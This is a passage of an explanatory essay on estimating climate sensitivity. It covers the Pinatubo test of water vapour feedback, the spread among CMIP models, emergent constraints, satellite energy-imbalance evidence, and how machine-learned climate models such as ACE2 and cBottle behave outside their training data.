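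Hansen, Lacis and colleagues published their forecast, *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (1992), about six months after the eruption. They assumed a haze nearly twice as thick as the one from El Chichón, a Mexican volcano that erupted in 1982. Their model forecast a dramatic but temporary break in global warming. The planet would cool by about half a degree, begin to recover in 1993 and return to greenhouse warming by the mid-1990s.

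Parker, Wilson and colleagues report in *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures* that global surface temperatures fell by up to 0.5 °C for some months in mid-1992. Temperatures gradually recovered in 1993. Discover (1994) notes that the model had also correctly forecast cool summers in continental interiors. The assumption about the haze held up too, since its forcing was about twice El Chichón's. The model did less well in the two northern winters after the eruption, when wind changes warmed the continents more than it had simulated.

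This success is weaker evidence about ECS than it may seem. Suppose the haze removes 2.5 watts per square metre, the peak value that Trenberth and Dai (2007) give, for two full years. Let C be the heat that warms the ocean's surface layer by one degree, about 8 watts per square metre for a year (enough for some 60 metres of water over the whole planet). After t years the temperature change is

ΔT = F/(κ − λ) × (1 − e^(−(κ − λ)t/C))

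The two invented models from the earlier table, with sensitivities of 2.8 and 5.3 °C, then cool by 0.49 and 0.52 °C. They differ by only 0.03 °C because the haze clears before the difference in λ has much effect. The El Niño of those years warmed the lower atmosphere by about 0.2 °C, which is much larger than that difference.

The eruption was a much better test of the water vapour feedback, because instruments could observe the vapour directly. If relative humidity stays constant, half a degree of cooling should remove about 3.5% of the vapour. The observed drop was about 3%. In *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo* (2002), Soden, Wetherald and colleagues showed that a climate model reproduced this drying. When they ran the model without the water vapour feedback, it cooled too little. Removing the whole feedback changes λ by far more than the difference between the two invented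 models, so the effect is visible even in a short event.

The water vapour feedback was about as strong as constant relative humidity implies, which is enough on its own to increase warming by about two thirds. Del Genio (2002) explains in *The dust settles on water vapor feedback* that some doubt had remained until then about even its sign. Water vapour adjusts to a new temperature within weeks, so a two-year cooling was long enough to test the feedback. The eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean take decades or longer to warm, and no eruption since thermometer records began has cooled the planet for long enough to show how the clouds above them will respond.

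## From many disagreeing models to one range of warming

Clouds are also the main reason climate models disagree about future warming. *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (Schlund, Lauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the models' equilibrium climate sensitivities (ECS) run from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in CMIP6, a recent round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. They ran from 2.1 to 4.7 °C in the previous round, CMIP5, so the spread widened as the models improved. The IPCC gives a much narrower likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, which it did not get by averaging the models.

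### What the models have in common

About 40 models take part in a round of CMIP. Researchers get each model's transient climate response (TCR) from a shared experiment in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. In another experiment, carbon dioxide quadruples at once. To estimate ECS from it, researchers plot the energy imbalance N against the warming over 150 simulated years, draw a straight line through the points, extend it to where N is zero, and halve the warming there. If N starts at 7.4 watts per square metre and falls by 1.2 for each degree of warming, the line reaches zero at 6.2 °C, so ECS is 3.1 °C. This method gives about 6% less warming than the best estimate for a model run until it settles, which would take thousands of simulated years.

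CMIP takes whatever models the centres submit, rather than sampling at random as an opinion poll does. The average of the results is therefore not necessarily the best estimate, and their spread does not necessarily measure the uncertainty. Some centres submit several models, and some use code from other centres. Schlund and colleagues warn that duplicated code makes the sample look larger than it is. For example, HadGEM3 and UKESM1 are two versions of the British Met Office's model, and both have low-cloud feedbacks near the top of the CMIP6 range, as Ceppi, Wilson Kemsley and colleagues note in *Emerging low-cloud feedback and adjustment in global satellite observations*. These feedbacks are probably one result about one family of cloud formulas, but in a simple tally they would be counted as two.

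A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose each model's ECS has a typical error s, and the errors of any two models have a correlation ρ. The average of n models then has a typical error of

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each model's typical error (s) is 1 °C and the errors of 36 models are independent, their average is typically off by about 0.17 °C. If the correlation between the models' errors (ρ) is 0.3, the average is typically off by about 0.57 °C, and adding more models could not bring that below about 0.55 °C. Nobody knows the real ρ, because calculating it would require knowing the true equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS).

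Weighting all models equally is still defensible. To discount a model for resembling others, researchers need a measure of resemblance, and they have not agreed on one. To weight models by performance, they have to choose which observations count, and modellers may have tuned their models to those observations. Averaging also cancels some errors, which is why the average of the models matched ancient climates that many individual models missed. But equal weighting gives a centre more influence if it submits four versions of its model, and it counts a model that gets the ice age badly wrong as much as one that gets it right.

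In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compromised by giving each family of models equal weight. Their results hardly changed when they weighted each model equally instead, which suggests that duplicate models had little effect. But no weighting can remove an error that every family shares, such as leaving out meltwater around Antarctica.

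### The hot models

Much of the extra spread in CMIP6 comes from the larger number of models with an ECS above 4.5 °C. Schlund and colleagues cite work by Zelinka and others that connects the increase to clouds outside the tropics, especially over the Southern Ocean, where clouds in some newer models contain more supercooled water. Modellers had good reasons for that change, but CESM2, one of the models that included it, simulated the ice age very poorly. Many of the high-ECS models also simulate faster warming in recent decades than was observed.

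In July 2025, a US Department of Energy review co-written by Koonin and Christy emphasized this disagreement among models. It gave their range as 1.8 to 5.7 °C, concluded that the models offer little guidance on how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and favored lower estimates based on observations. That September, more than 85 scientists published a joint reply of over 400 pages, calling the review biased, full of errors and unfit to inform policy.

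The review was right that the spread is wide and that many models warm too much. But this is a poor argument against the IPCC's range, because the IPCC's *Figure 7.18* shows the CMIP6 values only for comparison, and they were "not directly used as a line of evidence". The preference for lower, observation-based estimates is a more serious challenge, and it depends on how we should interpret the warming so far.

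### Three kinds of evidence

In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put ECS between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020), 25 researchers narrowed the range using three kinds of evidence: studies of individual feedbacks (process evidence), the warming since the nineteenth century (historical evidence), and ancient climates.

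Sherwood and colleagues deliberately left the models' ECS values out of their evidence. The models do not cover everything scientists know, or don't know, about feedbacks. Modellers may also have discarded versions that warmed too much or too little over the twentieth century, so using both the models' ECS values and the historical warming could count some of the same evidence twice. Sherwood and colleagues instead used models mostly to work out what observations we should expect if ECS had a given value.

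To combine the three kinds of evidence, they considered each possible value of ECS and asked how probable each kind of evidence would be if that value were true. They multiplied the three probabilities together, then multiplied the result by a *prior*, the probability they gave that value before looking at the evidence.

We can follow a simplified version with the feedback parameter λ. The process evidence alone gives about −1.30 with a standard error of 0.44, and the historical evidence gives −1.07 with a standard error of 0.55. Multiplying two bell curves produces a third, whose centre is the average of the two weighted by one over the error squared:

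λ = (−1.30/0.44² − 1.07/0.55²) / (1/0.44² + 1/0.55²) = −1.21

The new standard error is 0.34, smaller than either of the first two. With a forcing of 4.0 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide, ECS is 3.3 °C, with a 90% range of about 2.3 to 6.2 °C. The upper end of that range is still very high, and ancient climates are the main evidence for lowering it. The table shows the full results and how they change when each kind of evidence is left out.

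| Evidence | 66% range of ECS (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without individual feedbacks | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without historical warming | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without ancient climates | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| All three, with another prior | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |

In the first four rows, the prior treats all values of each feedback as equally likely. In the last row, it instead treats all values of ECS up to 20 °C as equally likely. ECS can be spread this evenly only if the feedbacks tend to cancel each other, so if we learned that the snow feedback was strong, we would have to expect a weaker cloud feedback. Sherwood and colleagues know of no evidence for such a link, and they include this prior as a test.

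Multiplying is valid only if the errors in the three kinds of evidence are independent. If one mistake pushes two of them in the same direction, they will seem to confirm each other. Sherwood and colleagues therefore checked each likely mistake and found that several would push the estimates in opposite directions. For example, if doubled carbon dioxide produces more forcing than they assumed, the historical estimate of ECS is too high and the ancient one is too low, so combining them cancels some of the error. The one serious exception they found concerns the Pacific Ocean.

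The IPCC's 2021 assessment drew on much of the same evidence and gave a best estimate of 3 °C, with a 90% range of 2 to 5 °C. The IPCC has high confidence in the bottom of that range but only medium confidence in the top. For TCR, its best estimate was 1.8 °C, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 2.4 °C.

### How an emergent constraint works

The IPCC also used *emergent constraints*, a method that Sherwood and colleagues left out of their main calculation. An emergent constraint is a relationship across models between something we can observe today and future warming. We can use the real-world observation to judge which part of the models' range of warming to believe.

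Suppose five invented models warmed by 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 °C per decade in recent decades, and that their TCRs are 1.3, 1.9, 1.8, 2.5 and 2.5 °C. The best straight line through these points is

TCR = 0.5 + 6.0 × trend

The real planet, we will say, warmed by 0.20 °C per decade. Inserting that gives a TCR of 1.7 °C.

Two errors set the width of the range. The models do not lie exactly on the fitted line, and the standard formula for predicting a new point turns their scatter into an error of 0.25 °C. Internal variability also affects the observed trend. If it could easily have shifted the trend by 0.03 °C per decade, that adds an error of 6.0 × 0.03, or 0.18 °C. Squaring the two errors, adding them and taking the square root gives 0.31 °C. The 66% range is then about 1.4 to 2.0 °C, so the two models at 2.5 °C look too sensitive.

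Because the calculation is easy, researchers can test many statistics and find some that correlate with ECS by chance. Climate models produce thousands of statistics, and there are only a few dozen models. A researcher who tried 1,000 statistics unrelated to ECS would expect about 50 to pass the usual 5% significance test. A physical explanation offers some protection, but people are good at explaining correlations they have already found. In 2018, Caldwell and colleagues examined 19 published constraints on ECS and considered only four credible.

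A new round of CMIP provides a better test, because nobody could have picked a statistic to fit models that did not exist yet. Schlund and colleagues recalculated 11 published constraints with CMIP6, ten of them based directly or indirectly on clouds. Eight were statistically significant in CMIP5, but only five were in CMIP6. On average, the 66% ranges were 51% wider and the best estimates were 12% higher.

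Some constraints failed in CMIP6. One, based on the false second band of heavy rain in the tropical Pacific, explained 33% of the differences in ECS between CMIP5 models but less than 1% in CMIP6. In another, based on errors in humidity, a feature that went with high sensitivity in CMIP5 went with low sensitivity in CMIP6. A constraint based on the seasonal response of low ocean clouds to sea temperature did surprisingly well, explaining 62% of the differences in CMIP6. In CMIP5 it had explained 38% for roughly the set of models used in the original study, but only 5% once Schlund and colleagues added 11 more.

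Five successes out of 11 is still far more than chance would produce, so the method finds something real. Schlund and colleagues suggest an explanation for the decline. In CMIP5, most of the disagreement came from low clouds over subtropical oceans, and most of the constraints they tested concern such clouds. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean added a new source of disagreement, which those constraints do not measure. Schlund and colleagues recommend treating a constraint based on a cloud process as evidence about that process, not about ECS as a whole. A constraint may give a narrow range only because the models all left out the same thing.

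### A constraint that came from theory

One constraint that failed had seemed more trustworthy than most, because Peter Cox and colleagues had derived it from a simple equation in 2018 before checking it against the models. The climate can be pictured as a ball on a spring that the weather keeps knocking at random. The weaker the spring, the further the ball wanders and the more slowly it returns. A sensitive climate has a weak spring, because λ is close to zero. Its temperature should therefore vary more from year to year, and a warm year should more often be followed by another.

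Cox and colleagues measured both effects with one number, Ψ. It is the standard deviation of yearly temperatures divided by √(−ln α), where α is the correlation between one year and the next. In the simple equation,

ECS = √2 × (F₂ₓ/σ) × Ψ

F₂ₓ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, and σ is the strength of the random disturbances. We can calculate Ψ from thermometer records. If σ is about the same in every model, Ψ should predict ECS, and it did across the CMIP5 models. Cox and colleagues estimated an ECS of 2.8 °C, give or take 0.6.

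In *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (2024), Williamson, Cox and colleagues investigated why the constraint stopped working. The correlation between Ψ and ECS was 0.66 in their CMIP5 models but 0.31 in CMIP6. They found that the assumption that σ is unrelated to ECS had failed. The correlation between the two was only −0.09 in CMIP5 but −0.58 in CMIP6. The more sensitive models had weaker feedbacks pulling temperature back to equilibrium, but they also had weaker random forcing, so their temperatures did not vary much more than those of other models.

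When Williamson and colleagues divided Ψ by each model's own σ, the relation reappeared in both sets of models. This supports the theory, but the constraint still cannot be used because nobody can yet measure σ well enough for the real planet. The equation was sound, but the constraint also assumed that σ and ECS were unrelated across models. That assumption held in CMIP5 but not in CMIP6, and Williamson and colleagues do not know why. Cox and colleagues could not have predicted this from CMIP5.

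The result also depended partly on which run was chosen for each model. Many centres run the same model several times from different starting states, and any of these runs could be used in the calculation. Williamson and colleagues picked one run per model at random and calculated the correlation, repeating this 1,000 times. In CMIP5, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.82, although values near either end were rare.

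### Why past warming favoured low values

Constraints based on past warming make more obvious sense, since a model that has warmed too fast so far will probably keep doing so. In 2020, Tokarska and colleagues published a constraint based on warming from 1981 to 2014, and other groups published similar ones. According to Gyuleva and colleagues, nearly all of these put the top of the 90% range for TCR below 2.4 °C, which excluded the fastest-warming models. These results helped convince many climate scientists that the hot models were wrong.

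However, the planet warmed in different places from the models. In most models the eastern tropical Pacific warms strongly, as in an El Niño. Between 1980 and 2005 the real eastern Pacific warmed little or cooled, while the western Pacific warmed. The planet therefore lost more energy per degree of warming than it would have with the models' pattern, partly because cool water in the east favours low clouds. This is the same *pattern effect* that complicates estimates from the ice age, but here it makes ECS look too low instead of too high.

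Sherwood and colleagues estimated that the pattern had made λ more negative by about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.3. Without a correction, their historical evidence would point to a λ of about −1.6 and an ECS of 2.5 °C. With it, λ is −1.07 and ECS is 3.7 °C. If the correction is right, observed warming no longer provides much of a case for low sensitivity. Whether it is right depends on why the Pacific behaved as it did.

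If internal variability caused the pattern, or if the deep ocean or volcanic eruptions only delayed warming in the east, the pattern will fade and the planet will warm faster than the record up to 2014 suggested. But carbon dioxide itself may favour a cool eastern Pacific, through some process the models get wrong. In that case, the pattern may last and its clouds may keep limiting the warming, which would put ECS nearer to 2.5 °C.

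Sherwood and colleagues worried about this shared mistake. They had also assumed fairly even warming when they estimated the cloud feedback, so a lasting Pacific pattern would make both the historical and the process estimates too high. When they treated part of the error as common to both, the 90% range from those two kinds of evidence widened only slightly, from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. But they assumed the shared error was random and moderate in size, and the test can't show how likely a lasting pattern is.

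A shared error in the models would also undermine the constraints more fundamentally. The fitted line describes how past and future warming are related in models where the eastern Pacific warms early. If no model reproduces how the real Pacific behaves, the line may not apply to the Earth. Armour and colleagues made this argument in 2024 and concluded that constraints from past warming had been biased.

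### The gap in the energy imbalance

Satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance provide a different kind of evidence. Ceppi and colleagues calculate that the imbalance grew by 0.44 watts per square metre per decade from mid-2003 to mid-2024. That is a rise of 0.92 watts per square metre over 21 years, about as much as the average imbalance over the period. Mauritsen and colleagues found in 2025 that the imbalance was rising twice as fast as models had projected.

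Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, show that the observed trend in the total imbalance does not by itself imply that the climate is more sensitive than we thought. Across the CMIP6 models, that trend has no clear relation to ECS. A sensitive model absorbs more sunlight as it warms, because it loses more snow, ice and cloud. But it also warms faster and so emits more infrared, and the two effects largely cancel in the total.

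They therefore looked at absorbed sunlight and infrared separately. Imagine two models whose imbalance grows by 0.3 watts per decade. In the less sensitive one, absorbed sunlight contributes 0.2 and infrared 0.1, because the extra infrared that greenhouse gases trap exceeds the extra that the slowly warming surface emits. In the more sensitive one, absorbed sunlight contributes 0.8 and infrared −0.5. A satellite can distinguish the two models only if it measures each part separately.

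The real planet looks much more like the second. Absorbed sunlight rose by 0.86 watts per square metre per decade in the period Ceppi and colleagues studied, so the infrared part must have been about −0.42. All models with an ECS below 2.5 °C had very weak trends in both parts, and every model at or below 2.93 °C fell outside the satellite range for 2001 to 2023. An ECS of 2.5 °C would fit only if the warming effect of cleaner air were at least 50% larger than Myhre and colleagues assumed, which they consider unlikely.

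Their result does little to constrain the top of the range. Trends varied widely among models with an ECS of 4 °C or more, so the satellite data cannot distinguish 4 °C from 5 °C. The Pacific also affects the comparison. Myhre and colleagues tested for this with atmosphere models given the observed sea temperatures, and a low-sensitivity model still fell well short of the satellite trends.

### A higher range for TCR

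By 2025, the less sensitive models fitted the warming record better, while the more sensitive ones fitted the satellite data better. To compare the two sets of observations, Gyuleva and colleagues used each to build an emergent constraint on TCR. Temperatures from 1981 to 2024 gave a range of 1.2 to 2.2 °C, with a best estimate of 1.7 °C. Satellite trends from 2001 to 2024 gave 1.8 to 3.0 °C, with a best estimate of 2.4 °C. No model matched both sets of observations.

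Gyuleva and colleagues suspected internal variability and built a statistical filter to remove it. Repeated runs of one model differ only because of internal variability, so the gap between one run and the average of all the runs is the effect of variability on that run. They trained a regression to predict this gap from a map of the year's surface temperatures, then applied it to the observed maps and subtracted its estimates from the real record.

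For 1981 to 2014, the period Tokarska and colleagues had used, the filter raised the warming trend by 0.026 °C per decade and the estimate of TCR by 0.21 °C. Including the years up to 2024 raised the TCR estimate further, for a total increase of about 0.3 °C. The earlier constraints had therefore been too low, partly because of internal variability.

Variability explained only part of the conflict. For 1981 to 2024, the filter raised the estimate from temperatures by only 0.1 °C and hardly changed the estimate from satellites. The gap shrank more when Gyuleva and colleagues used the same years for both. Temperatures from 2001 to 2024 gave a best estimate of 2.0 °C, and one family of models now fitted both records. The researchers think that the real climate may have shifted towards faster warming, that the models may misrepresent how temperature and the energy imbalance are connected, or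 both. They also cannot rule out that the filter missed some variability.

Another weakness of the filter is that it picks out any pattern that looks like a cool phase of the Pacific, whatever caused it. If carbon dioxide is causing such patterns, the filter will remove part of the planet's real response as if it were variability.

Gyuleva and colleagues propose a transient climate response (TCR) of 1.9 to 2.6 °C, which is entirely above the IPCC's best estimate of 1.8 °C. If total forcing reached 5.0 watts per square metre, 25% more than the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, a TCR of 1.8 °C would imply about 2.3 °C of warming, and the proposed range would imply about 2.4 to 3.3 °C.

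The paper took its range from the overlap between the temperature and satellite ranges, but the overlap of two 90% ranges is not itself a 90% range. The overlap also shrinks as the two estimates diverge, so this method gives a more precise answer when the evidence agrees less. The upper limit depends on the choice of temperature range as well. The range from 1981 to 2024, which the paper describes as the statistically conservative choice, would have given 2.3 °C instead of 2.6 °C. The evidence that TCR is above the old constraints is stronger than the evidence for these particular limits.

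### Evidence pointing the other way

Low clouds are the obvious place to look for signs that the planet is much more sensitive than the models. Ceppi and colleagues found that a loss of low cloud accounted for half of the growth in the imbalance, or 0.22 watts per square metre per decade. They attribute 0.09 of this to cloud feedback, 0.05 to the direct effect of greenhouse gases on clouds, 0.03 to cleaner air and only 0.01 to natural variability, though the last figure has an error of 0.08.

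Ceppi and colleagues found that the CMIP6 models they examined simulate losses of low cloud like the observed one, so they see no sign of a strong low-cloud feedback that all the models lack. If the models do underestimate how much Earth's energy imbalance has grown, the cause is probably something else, such as higher clouds, ice or the assumed forcing. But they examined only a few models, several with high climate sensitivity, so the comparison could miss an error common in the rest.

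Bimpiri and colleagues compared 30 models with satellite data up to 2025 and found less disagreement than the trend alone suggests. Thirteen models matched the observed average size of the imbalance, and 10 matched its growth. The models' imbalance tended to be too large at the start of the period and too small at the end. If the planet were simply more sensitive than the models, its imbalance should not have started below theirs, so they favour internal variability or errors in the forcing. Changes in the Pacific fit this explanation, since its eastern side has warmed more since 2006 and may have lost some of the cloud it gained earlier. Air pollution has also fallen faster than the CMIP6 scenarios assumed, which would be an error in the forcing.

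KACE-1-0-G, a Korean model, came very close to the observed trend only because its imbalance jumps upwards between 2014 and 2015, where the historical run ends and the future scenario begins. It has almost no trend before or after the jump. Bimpiri and colleagues suspect that the modellers left volcanic haze out of the scenario. Ranking models by this trend alone would have put KACE-1-0-G near the top.

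None of this makes the low estimates credible again. The size of the imbalance depends on ECS more clearly than its growth does, and Bimpiri and colleagues find that models with an ECS of 3 to 5 °C fit the size best. The imbalance also matters directly for policy. *Constraints on climate change stabilization based on observations of Earth's energy imbalance* (Douville and Allan, 2026) uses it to correct projections of how fast the Earth gains heat. The paper finds it very unlikely that this rate will start to fall before the early 2040s, even with low emissions. That is over ten years later than the uncorrected models indicate.

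Satellite data count against models with an ECS of 2.93 °C or lower, and the corrected estimates from ancient climates put the top of the 90% range at 4.0 °C. Together these results would narrow ECS a good deal, but both rely on models for how clouds respond to the pattern of warming. If real clouds respond more strongly than modeled ones, the correction for ancient climates is too small and the true upper limit is lower. The recent warming of the eastern Pacific would also explain more of the satellite trend, which would weaken the case against the less sensitive models. The lower and upper limits would then both be too high, and comparing them would not reveal the error because both would be off in the same direction.

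## Testing physical and machine-learned models outside their data

The upper and lower limits on climate sensitivity both depend on how physical models simulate clouds. A model that learned the atmosphere's behavior from observations would not contain those models' cloud formulas, so it might provide a more independent check. Several groups have built such models. Their results show how much a projection depends on physics, because these models contain less of it and are still used to project conditions nobody has observed.

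### Physical, learned and hybrid models

All the climate models described so far are physical models, which solve equations for moving air and water and use parameterisations for clouds. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the output matches a set of examples. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, uses that prediction as its next starting point, and repeats this for decades of simulated time. NVIDIA's cBottle generates separate snapshots of the weather for a given date and map of sea surface temperatures, without stepping through time.

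Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid of the two approaches. It solves the physical equations for large-scale winds and uses a neural network only for processes too small for its grid to resolve.

Learned models run hundreds of times faster than physical ones. Most are trained on the ERA5 reanalysis, which comes partly from a physical weather model, so they learn some physics indirectly.

### How a model can fit the record and fail elsewhere

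During the years that ERA5 covers, carbon dioxide rose, the sea warmed and the land warmed, all at the same time. Suppose that over the training period the sea warms by 0.4 °C, the forcing from carbon dioxide rises by 0.8 watts per square metre, and the land warms by 0.8 °C. A network could learn either of these rules:

land warming = 2 × sea warming

land warming = 1 × rise in forcing

Both rules fit the data perfectly. But if the sea warms by 4 °C and carbon dioxide stays the same, one rule gives 8 °C of warming on land and the other gives none. Physical models give somewhat more than 4 °C. More data from the same period would not help distinguish the rules, because sea temperature and forcing rose together throughout it.

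ACE2 learned something close to the second rule. Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, ran it 37 times with the observed rise in carbon dioxide and 37 times with constant carbon dioxide, using observed sea temperatures in both cases. ACE2 reproduced the warming over land when carbon dioxide rose, but that warming disappeared when carbon dioxide was constant. Physical models keep about two-thirds of that warming when all outside forcings stay at preindustrial levels (0.60 °C instead of 0.90 °C over 34 years), because a warmer sea also warms the air over land.

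A network can also learn that a major El Niño occurs at a particular carbon dioxide concentration, because the concentration rises so steadily that each value corresponds to a date. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for leaving carbon dioxide out of the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), in which groups run learned and hybrid models through the same experiments.

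Leaving carbon dioxide out of the inputs creates the opposite problem, because a network may then learn to link its effects to the sea. Most of the AIMIP models simulate cooling in the lower stratosphere, as observed, although their inputs include neither carbon dioxide nor ozone. Manabe and Wetherald predicted this cooling before anyone had a long record of it, but a network trained on data that include the cooling can match it without representing the cause.

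### AIMIP and a warmer ocean

Six groups submitted eight models to AIMIP. The groups were supposed to train them only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. Each model then simulated the atmosphere up to 2024, with observed sea temperatures and sea ice as inputs. Groups could also submit runs with the whole sea surface 2 °C and 4 °C warmer.

Most of the learned models matched ERA5's average climate more closely than GFDL-CM4, a physical model, did. The comparison favours the learned models because they were trained on ERA5, while GFDL-CM4 was not tuned to it. The learned models also reproduced the effects of El Niño well. The table shows how they performed outside their training data.

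| Model | Warming after 2014 | Response to a sea 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (high-resolution version) | Close to ERA5 | Close to the physical model |
| DLESyM | Close to ERA5 | Close to the physical model |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Close to ERA5 | Warms, but no more on land than at sea |
| ACE2 (version without carbon dioxide) | Too little | Land cools |
| cBottle | Too little | Land cools |
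| MD-1.5 | Too little | Land cools |

DLESyM had an advantage after 2014, because its training data ran to mid-2016.

Nobody knows the true response to a uniformly warmer sea, so Henn and colleagues could only compare the machine-learned models with physical ones. Still, cooling over land is implausible. Part of the cause may be that cBottle needs a sea temperature even for points on land. Its developers entered a constant 17 °C there, and this value stayed the same when the sea was warmed. But land warmed in the ArchesWeather models, which also use constant values there, and cooled in ACE2, which doesn't. Henn and colleagues conclude that the design of the networks must matter too.

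The three models that fell short of the warming after 2014 are the same three that cooled the land, so the ten held-out years gave some indication of how the models would behave in a much warmer climate. But the two ArchesWeather models followed the recent warming and still missed the extra warming on land.

Baxter and colleagues compared the AIMIP models' trends from 1981 to 2014 with those of physical models. Land in ERA5 warmed by 0.96 °C. Physical models gave between 0.63 and 1.06 °C, and the AIMIP models between −0.28 and 1.18 °C. Across the temperature and moisture trends they examined, the spread among AIMIP models was two to six times as wide as among physical models, even though nearly all the AIMIP models had trained on that period. NeuralGCM, which keeps the equations for large-scale winds, behaved most like the physical models.

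The clearest case of memorisation involves the winds high above the equator, which reverse direction in a cycle of a little over two years. The atmosphere generates this cycle without being driven by sea temperatures. cBottle's winds had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones until 2014 and −0.1 afterwards. cBottle generates each snapshot separately, so it cannot carry a cycle forward. Baxter and colleagues infer that it had learned which winds went with which map of sea temperatures, and that this stopped working once the maps were new.

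cBottle's land temperatures failed less visibly. Their year-to-year ups and downs matched ERA5 even better after 2014 than before, with a correlation of 0.87 instead of 0.78, but on average they were 0.85 °C too cold. Someone who checked only the correlation would have concluded that the model worked well on new data.

Physical models overestimate the warming several kilometres above the tropics by almost a factor of two, and the best learned models come closer to ERA5. But both kinds underestimate the trends in summer winds over Europe, even though those trends were in the learned models' training data. The learned models are trained to minimise global error over periods of hours to a month, and a slow regional trend contributes very little to that error.

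### ClimateBench v2 and its entry checks

In October 2026, Watson-Parris and colleagues set out ClimateBench v2, a benchmark for physical, learned and hybrid models. It is meant to measure how well a model can project regional temperature and rainfall in 2050, compared with 1995–2014, for a given path of emissions. Nobody can check these projections yet, so the benchmark relies on three tiers of indirect tests.

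The first tier is a set of entry checks. A model has to pass every required check that applies to it before it gets a score. The table lists some of these checks.

| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Energy imbalance when forcing is constant | Below 0.5 W/m² |
| Global rainfall and evaporation | Equal to within 0.05 mm a day |
| Warming of land relative to ocean after carbon dioxide quadruples | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
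| Arctic warming relative to the global average | At least 1.5 times |
| Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) | 1 to 7 °C |
| Aerosol forcing in 2015 | −2.0 to −0.5 W/m² |

These limits exclude models with broken physics but still allow large errors. The two invented models from the aerosol example, with ECS values of 2.8 and 5.3 °C, would both pass the last two checks.

Watson-Parris and colleagues applied the checks to 60 CMIP6 models. Only 12 had a run forced by aerosols alone, 8 had one that quadrupled carbon dioxide while holding sea temperatures fixed, and 7 supplied every required input. Most modelling centres had never run all the experiments, so the share of CMIP6 models that would pass is unknown. Many models failed individual checks, including the one on energy imbalance. For some other checks, it is unclear whether the models are wrong or the limits are too tight.

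### The decade after 2015

The second tier scores models mainly against observations from 2015 onwards. CMIP6's historical runs end in 2014, and the rules forbid training machine-learned models on anything later. This test covers models still in use, whereas most of the projections Hausfather and colleagues tested came from models that researchers had long ago replaced.

Each model submits several runs, and the score rewards runs that are close to the observation and that have a realistic spread. For M runs x₁ to x_M and an observation y, it is

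score = average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |xₘ − xₙ| over all pairs of different runs

and lower is better. Suppose the planet warms by 1.2 °C. Runs of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 °C miss by 0.2 °C on average and differ from each other by 0.133 °C on average, so they score 0.133. Three runs of exactly 1.0 °C also miss by 0.2 °C but score 0.2, because they leave no room for internal variability. The benchmark then compares each model with the median CMIP6 model:

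skill = 1 − (model's score / median model's score)

For global temperature, the CMIP6 models' skill ranged from +0.7 to −2.6. The worst model did worse than a forecast that temperatures would stay at their 1985–2014 average, which had a skill of about −1.5 to −1.8. CanESM5, UKESM1-0-LL and KACE-1-0-G all warmed too fast. A simple energy-balance model, fitted to observations up to 2014 and combined with an average regional pattern from CMIP6, reached +0.3 to +0.4 and beat the median full-scale model. However, the temperature comparison stops in 2022, and including the record warmth since then would probably have improved the faster-warming models' scores.

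Some of the errors may come from the forcing. The CMIP6 scenarios include neither the 2020 cut in the sulphur content of ships' fuel nor the water vapour that the Hunga Tonga eruption put into the stratosphere in 2022. These omissions lower a physical model's score even if its physics is right.

To estimate how much temperatures from 2015–2025 can reveal about warming by 2050, Watson-Parris and colleagues used a single run of the Norwegian model NorESM2-LM in place of the real planet. They fitted a simple climate model to the run's global temperatures, with only ECS and the strength of aerosol cooling unknown. Temperatures up to 2014 were still consistent with a high ECS masked by strong aerosol cooling, and the estimates of warming by 2050 were spread over almost 1 °C. Adding 2015–2025 cut the variance of those estimates by 42 to 54%, depending on which of three runs they used. Because variance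 is a squared quantity, this made the range about 24 to 32% narrower. Nearly all the information came from how warm the decade was compared with earlier years, as the trend within the decade was too noisy to help.

Watson-Parris and colleagues present this idealised result as an illustration. The real planet has more than two unknowns. The calculation also treats measurements as independent although they share a baseline, which probably makes the decade look more informative than it is.

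They also caution that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a projection. The decade's average warming is a single number, and a better model can miss it by chance because of internal variability. They therefore use it only to flag models inconsistent with what happened, not to rank them. It is still a hypothesis that the other scores predict accuracy in 2050.

High scores do not guarantee that anyone will use a model, either. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 60 papers that had cited ACE2 by June 2026 and found that only two had used it in a practical application that produced new knowledge.

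### Extreme weather

A main reason for wanting fast models is to simulate thousands of years of weather and count rare events, including some more extreme than any on record. For those counts to be right, a model's ordinary variability has to be right. Henn and colleagues measured how far each day departed from its monthly average in 1979, a year that most of the models had trained on. For most quantities other than rainfall, the learned models' variability was too small, typically by 2 to 10%.

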